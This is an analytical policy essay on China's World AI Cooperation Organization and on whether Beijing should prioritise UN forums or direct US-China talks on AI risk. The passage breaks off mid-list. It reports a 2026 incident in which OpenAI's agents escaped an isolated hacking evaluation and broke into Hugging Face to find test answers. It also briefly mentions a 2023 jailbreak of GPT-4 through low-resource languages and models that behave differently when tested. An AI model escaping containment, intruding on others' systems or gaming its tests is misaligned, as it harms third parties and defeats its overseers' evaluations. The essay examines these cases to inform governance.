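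Capacity building could add to some risks. Adapting a model to diagnose crop disease takes similar skills to removing its refusals. This is a small concern by itself, since people with bad intentions can learn the same techniques online. Publishing the parameters of very capable models is a larger concern. The International Dialogues on AI Safety recommended shutting down systems that cross a red line, but nobody can shut down every copy of a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

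Chinese officials could reply that these countries would rather have a capable model with some risk than no model, and for today's models that may be a reasonable choice. That choice becomes harder to defend as the models improve. The July pledges, as reported, set no capability threshold above which China would stop offering models as aid.

### From Li Qiang's proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference on July 26, 2025, when it was little more than an idea. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) reported the next day, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters. The sources said China wanted the organization to build capacity in the Global South and bring countries' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards closer together.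 Over time, it would produce a global framework and international standards for governing AI, while allowing national policies to differ.

Xi took up the idea at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea on November 1, 2025. On June 17, 2026, at the press conference launching their white paper on global governance, Chinese officials said they were speeding up the preparations, according to CGTN (2026). Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other governments signed the founding agreement on July 16, just under a year after Li's speech.

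Eight more countries signed within weeks. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam joined on July 30 and 31, bringing the total to 37, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On November 9, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun put the total at 38, just under a fifth of the UN's membership, and called them all founding members. He did not name the thirty-eighth in the remarks reported by the Shanghai business outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

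Signing a treaty usually shows that a government intends to join, but to be bound it must normally also ratify or accept the treaty under its own law. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on November 6, in the same sitting as laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Guo said that China was the first country to ratify. Russia accepted the agreement on November 18 by a decree of Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026), published by the broadcaster Vesti. By early December, only these two approvals had received much notice, though a smaller member could easily have completed its own without foreign coverage.

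The decree also instructs Russia's Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government. This suggests China is the depositary, the government that collects the approvals and announces when a treaty takes effect. It is not clear from the official accounts how many approvals the WAICO agreement needs. A treaty with no rule on this normally takes effect only when all the states that negotiated it have agreed to be bound, but founding agreements almost always set a lower number. By early December, there had been no announcement that the agreement had taken effect.

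WAICO was still being set up. The day after the signing, the Chinese state broadcaster's Italian service ran a headline about getting it fully working as soon as possible (CRI, *Cina*, 2026). Almost four months later, Guo was still talking about moving it toward actual operation, and he called China's ratification a sign of commitment to the preparatory process. He mentioned no secretary-general, staff or budget.

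### What the members agreed to

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) gives the fullest official summary. It confirms WAICO's seat, its commitment to the purposes of the UN Charter, and its independent status. Independence here means that WAICO is legally separate from the Chinese government. The summary also states that WAICO aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology's development beneficial, safe and fair.

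RCC, a body of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists three main functions for the new organization in its notice *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): harmonizing technical standards, making sure that different AI products can work together, and supporting open-source AI. The notice's objectives include wider access to AI technology and services and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, though none of the three functions is specifically about safety.

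The reference to the UN Charter does not give WAICO a UN mandate or make it answerable to the General Assembly. Any group of states can found an organization and promise to follow the Charter's purposes, which include peace, friendly relations and cooperation on economic and social problems. A UN specialized agency, such as the World Health Organization, has an agreement with the UN that governs how the two work together and requires the agency to report to a UN council. WAICO has announced no such agreement.

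The full text of the agreement does not seem to be publicly available, and the Chinese and Russian summaries omit the provisions that usually matter most: who funds the organization, what members must do, whether they can leave, and whether they vote equally, by consensus or in proportion to what they pay. When China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, outsiders could read its articles at the signing, including the voting formula and the number of ratifications needed. The WAICO text should eventually come out, because Article 102 of the UN Charter requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them, though only once they are in force.

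Until then, the official summary fits either a training and standards office that China pays for and directs or an organization in which 38 governments can outvote the host. Guo's November statement suggests something closer to the first, because he named practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South as WAICO's focus. He did not mention the global framework and standards that Xinhua's sources had described in 2025, although he spoke generally of building a fair system of AI governance.

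### Who joined and who stayed out

The full list of the first 29 signatories appeared in Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper. With the eight that followed in July, the known members are:

| Region | Signed on July 16, 2026 | Signed on July 30 or 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
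| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Several of these governments are on bad terms with Washington, including those of Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. Others, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and Vietnam, deal with both the United States and China and have large populations with an interest in how AI develops. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, to the ceremony, as a photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have signed.

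The United States did not join, and none of the 37 known signatories belongs to the G7 or the European Union. India did not sign either, although it is the most populous developing country and belongs to BRICS with China. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, also BRICS members, are not on the list, and neither are Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister attended the conference and welcomed cooperation with China.

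Far fewer governments accepted the invitation to join WAICO than received it. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Some governments that haven't joined may need longer to get approval at home. China has said that it welcomes more members, but WAICO doesn't yet represent most of the Global South.

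China is the only known member that develops models near the frontier, and Russia is a distant second. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, told Российская газета that Russia was one of the few countries with large language models of its own. That is true, but they are not among the world's leading models. Grigorenko also hoped that membership would help sell Russian technology abroad, a commercial reason for joining that has little to do with safety. Most of the other members will mainly use models built by companies elsewhere.

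This limits what WAICO can settle. If its members agreed on a rule for the most powerful models, it would apply to companies in only one member country, China, and not to American or British laboratories. China would have to decide whether to accept a restriction on its developers that their main competitors did not face.

### António Guterres at the launch

Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua, and added that "every nation needs a seat at the table." Qazi thought Guterres's presence gave the project some legitimacy that a purely Chinese program would lack.

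The remark was friendly, but it was not a UN endorsement. Guterres traced WAICO to a Chinese initiative, not to a General Assembly decision, and a secretary-general can't commit the UN's members to an organization that most of them have not joined. The two words also reached foreign readers through China's state news agency, which had every reason to pick the warmest phrase. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarizing Caixin's reporting, called the project an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system, but also mentioned that Guterres attended.

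In the rest of his speech, as Caixin Global reported it, Guterres praised China's work on open-source models as valuable for the world and warned that AI could destabilize global security. He asked for mutually recognized standards, grounded in international law, for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. The official summaries don't commit WAICO to producing these standards, but it could, since harmonizing technical standards is one of its listed functions.

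### Which safety tasks WAICO could take on

The most straightforward task is to train regulators. WAICO could use some of the 5,000 places to teach officials how to test a model, read a developer's safety report and investigate a failure. This would not require new powers or American participation. But a course on selling AI services would also count toward the 5,000, so the syllabus matters more than the number of places.

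WAICO could also organize testing in languages that the big developers neglect. In 2023 researchers got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. South Africa, Ethiopia, Laos and Mozambique are founding members, and their universities have speakers of languages that few engineers in Hangzhou or San Francisco know. A shared collection of test questions in 50 such languages would be cheap, and American companies could use it too.

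Common standards would help small countries, which can't afford to test every product themselves. If members accepted one another's results, Lesotho could rely on an assessment done in Brazil or China. But a weak test would spread as easily as a good one. For example, a model that gives detailed help with a cyberattack would pass a standard that covers only political content and data storage. Members would therefore need to see how a test works and repeat it, particularly if the developer and the tester are in the same country.

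A system for reporting accidents would also fit the organization. If a hospital in Kenya found that a model had begun to give dangerous advice after an update, WAICO could warn the other members that use the model. The system would be separate from the incident channel between China and the United States. The official summaries leave open whether WAICO's members have any duty to report accidents.

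WAICO could not inspect an American laboratory, carry an urgent message between two militaries, or verify that both leading powers were keeping to the same limit on dangerous capabilities. Inspecting Chinese laboratories is legally conceivable, because China is a member and could consent, but inspectors do not appear in the published summaries.

WAICO's members could take a more modest step that would bear directly on frontier AI risk. Chinese companies want governments to adopt their open-weight models, and most of the members are potential users. Before each major release, those members could ask for evidence about the model's dangerous capabilities, including public results from tests of whether it helps with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They would have to ask before the release because no one can control the parameters afterward. China could agree to this without waiting for Washington,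 and a foreign government could check whether the test results had been published.

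## The Chinese case for putting talks with Washington first

WAICO can't help China and the United States manage an AI emergency between them, and several Chinese experts want the two governments to work on such dangers directly and soon. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has made the fullest case for this, and Zhao Hai, Fu Ying and the law professor Xiao Junyong have each argued parts of it.

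These writers discuss which dangers are urgent and what the two governments could do about them. None seems to have written that talks with Washington should replace the UN route, or even rank above it, so the case for putting direct talks first is mostly an inference from what they treat as urgent.

### Failures that look like attacks

Xiao Qian (2026) wrote in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that China and the United States may find it hard to become partners in AI, but that they share a responsibility not to become "joint contributors to systemic, or even existential, risk." Two months later, she wrote in *Beyond the AI Race* that one side might mistake the other's malfunction for an attack because AI systems act quickly, which leaves officials less time to find out what happened before they respond. If the faulty system were American, Chinese officials would need a way to ask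 Washington about it and a reason to believe the answer.

Xiao's proposals in May were modest. She wanted the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating AI safety, agree on what their terms mean, and rehearse system failures in joint or parallel exercises. She also wanted them to explore ways of communicating about incidents, especially when responsibility is unclear. Her precedent was the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up hotlines and negotiated arms control despite their rivalry. She preferred "narrow, issue-specific areas" because sweeping frameworks for cooperation "may be unrealistic." She was discussing relations between the two countries, so her warning was about grand bargains with Washington, not the UN.

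Xiao has made the case in China as well as abroad. A Chinese version of another of her May articles opens a collection that CISS published in June 2026. According to the collection's introduction, CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and security since October 2019. Xiao therefore knows more than most about what American experts might accept. Her center also stands to benefit from more dialogue, though she may still be right about the danger.

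### An agenda written in Washington

Xiao made her sharpest criticism of her own government in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* on August 31, 2026. She wrote that China had published no clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, and that the United States was therefore shaping much of the international narrative and many of the proposed topics. The Chinese translation on the CISS website slightly softens the claim about American influence by adding "to some extent" (在一定程度上).

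She also criticized Washington for expanding sanctions and export controls while it sought talks on shared risks. The Chinese state media account Yuyuantantian published its terms for the dialogue the day before her article appeared. Those terms mainly concerned how the United States should behave and weren't an official list of what China wanted from the talks.

Xiao criticized how Beijing prepared for direct talks. She did not blame the missing agenda on the time officials spent at the UN or founding WAICO. She mentioned WAICO only to report that some people in US policy circles saw it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains.

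What happened next was consistent with Xiao's diagnosis. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, and the discussion left out chip export controls, which China had pressed in 2024. Three weeks earlier, Xiao had suggested emergency contact points between the two governments. The Chinese government could have publicly proposed something similar, but the US did so instead, though Chinese negotiators may have raised the idea privately.

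### Proposals by type of risk

Xiao's three categories of risk are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks to society. She took them from the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

She saw preventing misuse as the best opportunity for early cooperation. The two governments could name types of critical infrastructure that need protection from AI-enabled cyber incidents, and write voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither would accept. They could also cooperate against fraud and deepfakes, and make their systems for labeling AI-generated content compatible.

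The infrastructure proposals suit two governments well, because each could do great damage to the other's power grid or hospitals. The proposals would probably restrain the two states at least as much as they would the terrorists and criminals in Xiao's heading, since a criminal gang would ignore a voluntary list. Cooperation against fraud needs a bilateral forum less, because a gang can use an American or Chinese model from a third country to rob people in a fourth, and police in all four countries would have to help.

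Xiao thought the main obstacles were political, because experts had already discussed many of the technical questions in Track 2 meetings and the International Dialogues on AI Safety. She therefore recommended that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which would mostly constrain Washington.

For malfunctions, she proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. It could look for common ground on model evaluations, expectations for pre-release testing, risk classification and incident reporting. Bilateral talks make most sense here, since American and Chinese companies build most of the systems in question. American specialists have suggested suitable topics. At a Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment mentioned loss-of-control evaluations and the testing of systems that may behave differently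 when they recognize a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

Scientists would need somewhere to do this work. Xiao wrote that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. She suggested online platforms or meetings in third countries, and wanted researchers to be able to disagree openly without worrying that taking part would make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers.

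Her systemic risks included harm to children and disruption to jobs and education. She chose them because they might be the least politically sensitive, so the two governments could show goodwill without giving up much. That is a sensible way to start a difficult conversation, but every country faces these problems, so they don't require China to talk to Washington first.

Xiao's proposal for emergencies depends most clearly on the two governments. She wanted them to communicate about major safety incidents, unexpected behavior by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, failures of critical infrastructure, and newly found vulnerabilities. They could begin by naming contact points in the relevant agencies and formalize the arrangement later. She warned of an "expertise-authority gap" because companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments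 have the authority to manage a crisis. Officials using a secure line would therefore also need access to engineers who understand the model involved.

### Zhao Hai, Fu Ying and Xiao Junyong

At Davos, Zhao Hai called for the US and Chinese governments to revive their AI talks, and for the two peoples to discuss how to regulate AI and limit its harm to both societies. China Daily's Zhao Huanxin (2026), in *Panelists*, summarized Zhao Hai's view as a preference for bilateral regulation over containment. Zhao Hai was thus rejecting the American effort to hold China back. The article reports nothing from him about the UN, but the panel was about US-China relations, so a bilateral answer was the natural one.

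Fu Ying, the former vice minister, is even harder to place on one side. At the 2026 Munich Security Conference, she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. She thought turbulence in the international order gave China a chance both to strengthen solidarity in the Global South and to stabilize relations among the major powers, according to China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*. In Paris a year earlier, she had said China was creating a network for AI safety instead of a single research institute to let everyone take part and to strengthen capacity building, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. After that trip, Fu (2025) complained in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that "some countries" were trying to shut down platforms for cooperation. She evidently wanted more forums, including open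 ones.

Xiao Junyong of the Beijing Institute of Technology put more emphasis on weapons in *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026). Xiao argued that an underwater drone or other unmanned vehicle might malfunction, misjudge a situation or suffer a cyberattack. If it could carry nuclear weapons, the consequences might be irreversible, and its operators might have too little time to intervene. Xiao therefore urged China and the United States to work toward a ban on combining nuclear weapons with autonomous systems, and to set up channels for managing the risks of unmanned vehicles. Xiao also called on them to coordinate more closely in multilateral forums and cooperate on capacity building.

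Other Chinese scholars have similar preferences. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, for instance, stated his recommendation in the title of a 2026 piece, *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition Through Gradual, Pragmatic, and Modular Dialogue*.

### A lawyer's doubts about the UN

The newsletter Geopolitechs was more openly skeptical about the UN. In May 2024, just after the first official US-China talks on AI, it noted that the internet was 55 years old and the UN had still not produced a treaty on cybersecurity or data governance. Even negotiations on cybercrime, which every government claimed to oppose, were slow. Geopolitechs blamed states' suspicion of hidden motives in one another's proposals. It preferred the UN, but said consensus there on complex questions was becoming harder to reach.

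The UN has since done slightly better. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a convention on cybercrime, five years after deciding to negotiate one. So the UN can finish such work, but AI developers release several generations of models in five years.

The newsletter's alternatives did not include regular talks with Washington. It described the talks that had just taken place as a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue." Suspicion between governments can undermine bilateral talks as well as UN meetings. For AI in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the newsletter suggested existing arms control bodies or new processes. For more ordinary risks, it recommended starting with non-binding principles, modeled on a set of UN principles on business and human rights.

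Geopolitechs was also more doubtful than Xiao Qian about the gravest dangers, writing that concrete research might still be needed to prove they exist. It said strict rules would become possible if states reached a strong consensus, or after an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. It added that Chinese experts tended to prefer the UN framework because it represents developing countries. In 2024, at least, specialists who put talks with Washington first were probably a minority.

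### What the case assumes

Putting talks with Washington first seems to depend on three separate claims, and their support in Chinese writing is uneven.

**Only two states have the relevant systems and facts.** The clearest statement of this argument is an essay from the think tank CICIR, which, according to aisafetychina, contended that only China and the United States could lead the world toward an effective governance framework. Xiao Qian claimed more mildly that decisions in Beijing and Washington would shape the risks everyone faces. Part of this argument is official policy. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on May 19 that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together. The governments often lack the facts, as Xiao's point about expertise implies, but they have legal authority over most of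 the companies that have them.

**One argument for direct talks is that large forums are too slow and too public.** Xiao Qian and Xiao Junyong both wrote that AI leaves officials or operators little time, but neither wrote that the UN would therefore be too slow. Xiao Qian also wanted protected settings for scientists, which supports confidentiality but not limiting all serious discussion to two governments. On Zhao Hai's panel, the call for "continuous, candid, private conversations" between senior aides came from an American, the Harvard professor Graham Allison. Direct talks may also be too slow. If a weapon acts before its operators can stop it, a call between capitals will come too late to prevent the first strike, although it may still prevent the second.

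**Work on the UN route leaves direct risk reduction undone.** This argument would be the most serious challenge to Chinese policy, but none of these experts has clearly made it in print. Searches of Chinese-language writing by author and topic found no explicit criticism of the emphasis on the UN or WAICO, though such searches can miss articles and would not reveal private advice. The closest is Xiao Qian's remark in *Framing AI as a Race Is Strategically Counterproductive for Global Risk Governance* (2026) that struggles for dominance were replacing dialogue in global AI governance. She might have had Chinese institution-building partly in mind, but she named no country and mainly objected to treating AI as a race.

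### The Hugging Face intrusion, moved to China

An accident in July 2026 makes these claims easier to check. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. AI agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 16, Hugging Face said in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, that it didn't know which model was responsible, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on July 19, found the connection and told Hugging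 Face on July 20, and went public on July 21. On July 23, a White House official said that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

Now suppose that the agents had broken into a similar platform in Hangzhou, and that the two governments already had contact points of the kind Xiao proposed. In the two days after the platform noticed the intruder, these messages would matter most:

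| Time | Who tells whom | Message |
|---|---|---|
| First hours | The platform tells the Chinese authorities | An autonomous agent is in our systems, and this is what it has reached |
| First day | The Chinese contact point asks the American one | Is this a US government operation, or can you find the company responsible? |
| First day | The American contact point asks US developers | Are any of your agents behaving like this? |
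| First day | The American contact point answers the Chinese one | We know of no government operation, and we are asking the companies |
| Second day | The developer tells the US government and the platform | The agents are ours, we have stopped them, and you should cancel these stolen credentials |
| Second day | Each government tells its own cyber and military commands | Treat this as an accident while we check |

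If a Chinese developer's agents had broken into an American platform, the same messages would go in the opposite direction.

In the actual case, nobody could have sent the developer's message on the second day, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until a week after it ended. Until then, American officials could only have denied responsibility, and Beijing would have had no way to check the denial. Tom's Hardware reported that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell. A suspicious analyst in Beijing could easily have taken that for the work of an intelligence service.

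A question from Washington on the first day might still have shortened the delay. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and an official inquiry would have given its staff a reason to look at them again. But this would work only if both American and Chinese companies had to answer such questions promptly.

The exchange could also start small. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, has suggested "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Hugging Face's July 16 notice would have been enough for a first conversation.

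The example partly supports the claim about secrecy. The agents had exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software, and OpenAI (2026) reported the flaw privately to that company. If OpenAI had warned 193 governments before a fix was ready, the news would probably have reached people who wanted to exploit the flaw. But American officials would also hesitate to tell Beijing about an unfixed flaw in software that American companies rely on. Secrecy is therefore a reason to keep the group small, but also to expect that two rivals will tell each other less than they should.

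Xiao drew a different lesson from the incident. She wrote that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped contain the agent, and took this as a sign that international cooperation matters when AI fails. Hugging Face said it used the model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events after safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. Whatever the model's exact role, Hugging Face didn't need the Chinese government's agreement, because it ran the open-weight model on its own computers. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) argued from the same facts that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of a useful defense. That is a good reason to keep open models available, but it has little bearing on whether to set up a hotline.

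### The reply from the UN route

Supporters of the UN route can accept most of the messages in the table, since China's official position allows for direct talks. Their better objection is that a line between Washington and Beijing would not warn victims in other countries. OpenAI found that its agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the Hugging Face incident. If one of those services had been in Brazil, its owner would have needed a warning too. A victim in Nairobi might have had no government contact to call.

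UN officials made a general version of this argument in Shanghai that July. They and other leaders called cross-border cooperation critical for managing AI's risks and for bringing its benefits to developing countries, according to Caixin's *U.N. Officials Urge Multilateral AI Rules to Avert Economic Divide* (2026). In his speech at the same conference, Xi Jinping called for "a consensus-based global governance framework," as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

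They also argue that a large forum need not be slow in an emergency, because it can spend months or years negotiating a procedure that two countries can then use in minutes. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It obliges a country that has an accident to warn any other state the accident might affect, either directly or through the agency. The UN has also kept a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents since 2024. It could do the same for AI, so that countries could contact each other about an accident without waiting for a General Assembly debate.

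A universal system might also make Washington and Beijing more honest about accidents. Both have companies to protect, and they might agree to keep the details of an embarrassing accident to themselves. Other governments would be more likely to hear about it if both had accepted a duty to report to everyone who might be affected.

But the Chernobyl convention followed a disaster that nobody could deny, and the states that joined it agreed to report radiation, which their neighbors could measure themselves. An AI agent's origin is harder to establish, as Hugging Face found. A UN directory could tell Chinese officials whom to call in Washington, but they would still have to decide whether to believe that person. Xiao's working group and joint exercises would let officials from both countries get to know one another before an emergency.

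## Chinese proposals to combine the two routes

Several Chinese experts would combine the UN route with direct talks, having Beijing and Washington address some dangers alone or first and leave the rest to wider forums. Researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance proposed the simplest division in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). They assigned crisis communication, military AI, misuse of models and emergency response to the US-China channel, and "inclusive and beneficial" governance to multilateral bodies.

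The two routes are hard to separate in practice, because a safety test that two governments design for their own companies may become a rule for everyone. Three proposals from the week of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 connect the routes in different ways.

### Agree between two, then widen

Sun Chenghao is a colleague of Xiao Qian's at Tsinghua University. His *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) started from the 2024 understanding that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. He thought Trump's wish to look like a "peace president" left room to build on that understanding.

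Under Sun's proposal, China and the United States would first encourage other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the same principle. They could then jointly promote statements at the UN on human control of nuclear weapons and responsible use of military AI. Sun would also extend the principle to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential." He left the definition of these systems open and suggested that Track 2 experts begin work on it.

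Meanwhile, the two governments would together make the principle more specific by breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps and looking for the risks AI brings to each. Sun thought that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications was unrealistic and that AI might have benefits there, so he wanted the two sides to find "mutually acceptable red lines."

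For example, suppose software analyzing satellite data reports incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to decide orders a launch. A human would have made the decision, as the 2024 understanding requires, but would have relied entirely on the software. A red line could require a separate warning system, built without the same software, to confirm the attack before any launch.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found a similar gap in *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025). No governance framework dealt specifically with AI and nuclear weapons, and existing initiatives had mostly concentrated on human control of decisions. More signatures under that principle would help a little. Sun's step-by-step assessment would probably help more, but it is much harder to negotiate.

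The wider agreement has an American precedent. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to promise that AI would never make decisions on nuclear weapons. He said the norm would be "very welcome in a P5 context," meaning among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, as *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reported. Britain and France had already made commitments similar to America's, he said, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia* (2024). Of the three countries Sun named, that leaves only Russia to persuade.

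In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding blueprint on military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed on much the same principle of human control over nuclear weapons. Beijing may have objected to another part of the blueprint, which covered far more than nuclear weapons, but the sequence gives some support to Sun's idea of starting with two governments.

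Sun acknowledged that secrecy, distrust and the difficulty of verification stand in the way. A list of the weak points in a country's nuclear command system would also be useful to anyone planning to attack it. Inspectors would find it harder to tell how far an officer relied on a model than to count missiles. Sun advised the two governments to promote their existing consensus on military matters and not rush into technical cooperation, which suggests he expected the detailed work to stay in Track 2 for some time.

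### Two states lead and the rest take part

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, published its essay *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) on May 13, the day Trump's visit began. The essay starts from the danger of war rather than from AI. It says that the old international order is breaking down before a new one exists, and that the last such transitions followed the two world wars. It describes US-China relations as a "strategic stalemate" in which the two powers urgently need to find a way to coexist.

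They saw AI as one area where the two countries needed to build stability. According to aisafetychina, they warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, information, financial and social security problems. They concluded that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to move the international community toward an effective governance framework.

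The claim about capacity is strong. Other countries can also convene governments, as Britain did at Bletchley Park, but a proposal backed by both Beijing and Washington starts with a large advantage.

For example, the two governments could draft a list of dangerous capabilities that developers must test for. They would apply it to their own companies, present it jointly at the UN and negotiate changes with other countries. Most of the benefit would come early, when the leading developers began testing, even if the wider negotiations took years.

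Washington may not want to draft global AI norms with Beijing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States would put its "best practices" and "values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world" (quoted in CGAIG, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). The Fudan researchers saw this as an ambition to set global norms through the bilateral dialogue. Beijing would also have to explain to its partners in the Global South why it had settled the first draft with the Americans.

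Both governments would also need to clarify which of their own institutions are responsible for AI. Asia Society's June 2026 paper *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that no single American institution was clearly responsible for evaluating models, deciding on their release or negotiating with China about their risks. China had a similar problem, with authority spread across many ministries and agencies. Joint leadership by the two countries also stops when either government loses interest, as happened in 2025.

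### Direct talks under conditions

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was less optimistic about what the two governments could do together. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) expected Washington to keep control of key technologies and international rule-setting. She also wrote that China would not be "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She still favored direct talks, as long as they were based on reciprocity, clear boundaries and openness to other countries.

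Cai's condition of reciprocity mainly concerns testing. She wrote that China could support compatible evaluation formats, shared terms for risks and exchanges on testing methods. She also wrote that it could not accept one country's test results as an international standard, or safety evaluations used as a pretext for intrusive audits of a model's parameters, training data or core engineering.

Under these terms, American and Chinese developers could each test whether their models can help someone design a pathogen, then exchange the questions and scores without handing over the models. Each side would have to trust the other's report unless the developer had published the model's parameters, which would let outsiders repeat the tests. Chinese developers publish parameters more often than the leading American ones, so American researchers can repeat more of the other side's tests. Neither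 side could check a system still inside the other's laboratory, where the first signs of a loss of control would probably appear.

A dispute over chips suggests that Chinese objections to American testing are serious. In May, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. US rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing and gave the US government a share of the revenue. According to CGAIG, Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by the time of writing, and Beijing could see accepting the terms as recognizing Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. China also wanted to build up its own chip industry, so the testing requirement was only one possible reason for the delay.

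Cai accepted discussion of cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command. But she warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent as security matters.

Open models make this boundary difficult to maintain. According to CGAIG, the *Wall Street Journal* reported before the summit that the two sides were considering three topics, including large-scale attacks by non-state actors using open-source frontier models. Officials can hardly discuss that danger without asking whether developers should withhold some models from release. Cai's wording would allow a narrow restriction, but she did not suggest where it should begin.

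She did not demand that Washington lift its chip controls, which makes her terms easier to meet than those China brought to the 2024 talks. Other Chinese experts may be less patient. The May article from CGAIG called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity." The November summit took place amid new American curbs on AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

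On openness, Cai said the UN, the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization had a role to play. She also wanted China, the United States and other capable countries to help developing countries with computing power, data, talent and infrastructure.

The three proposals would require different concessions:

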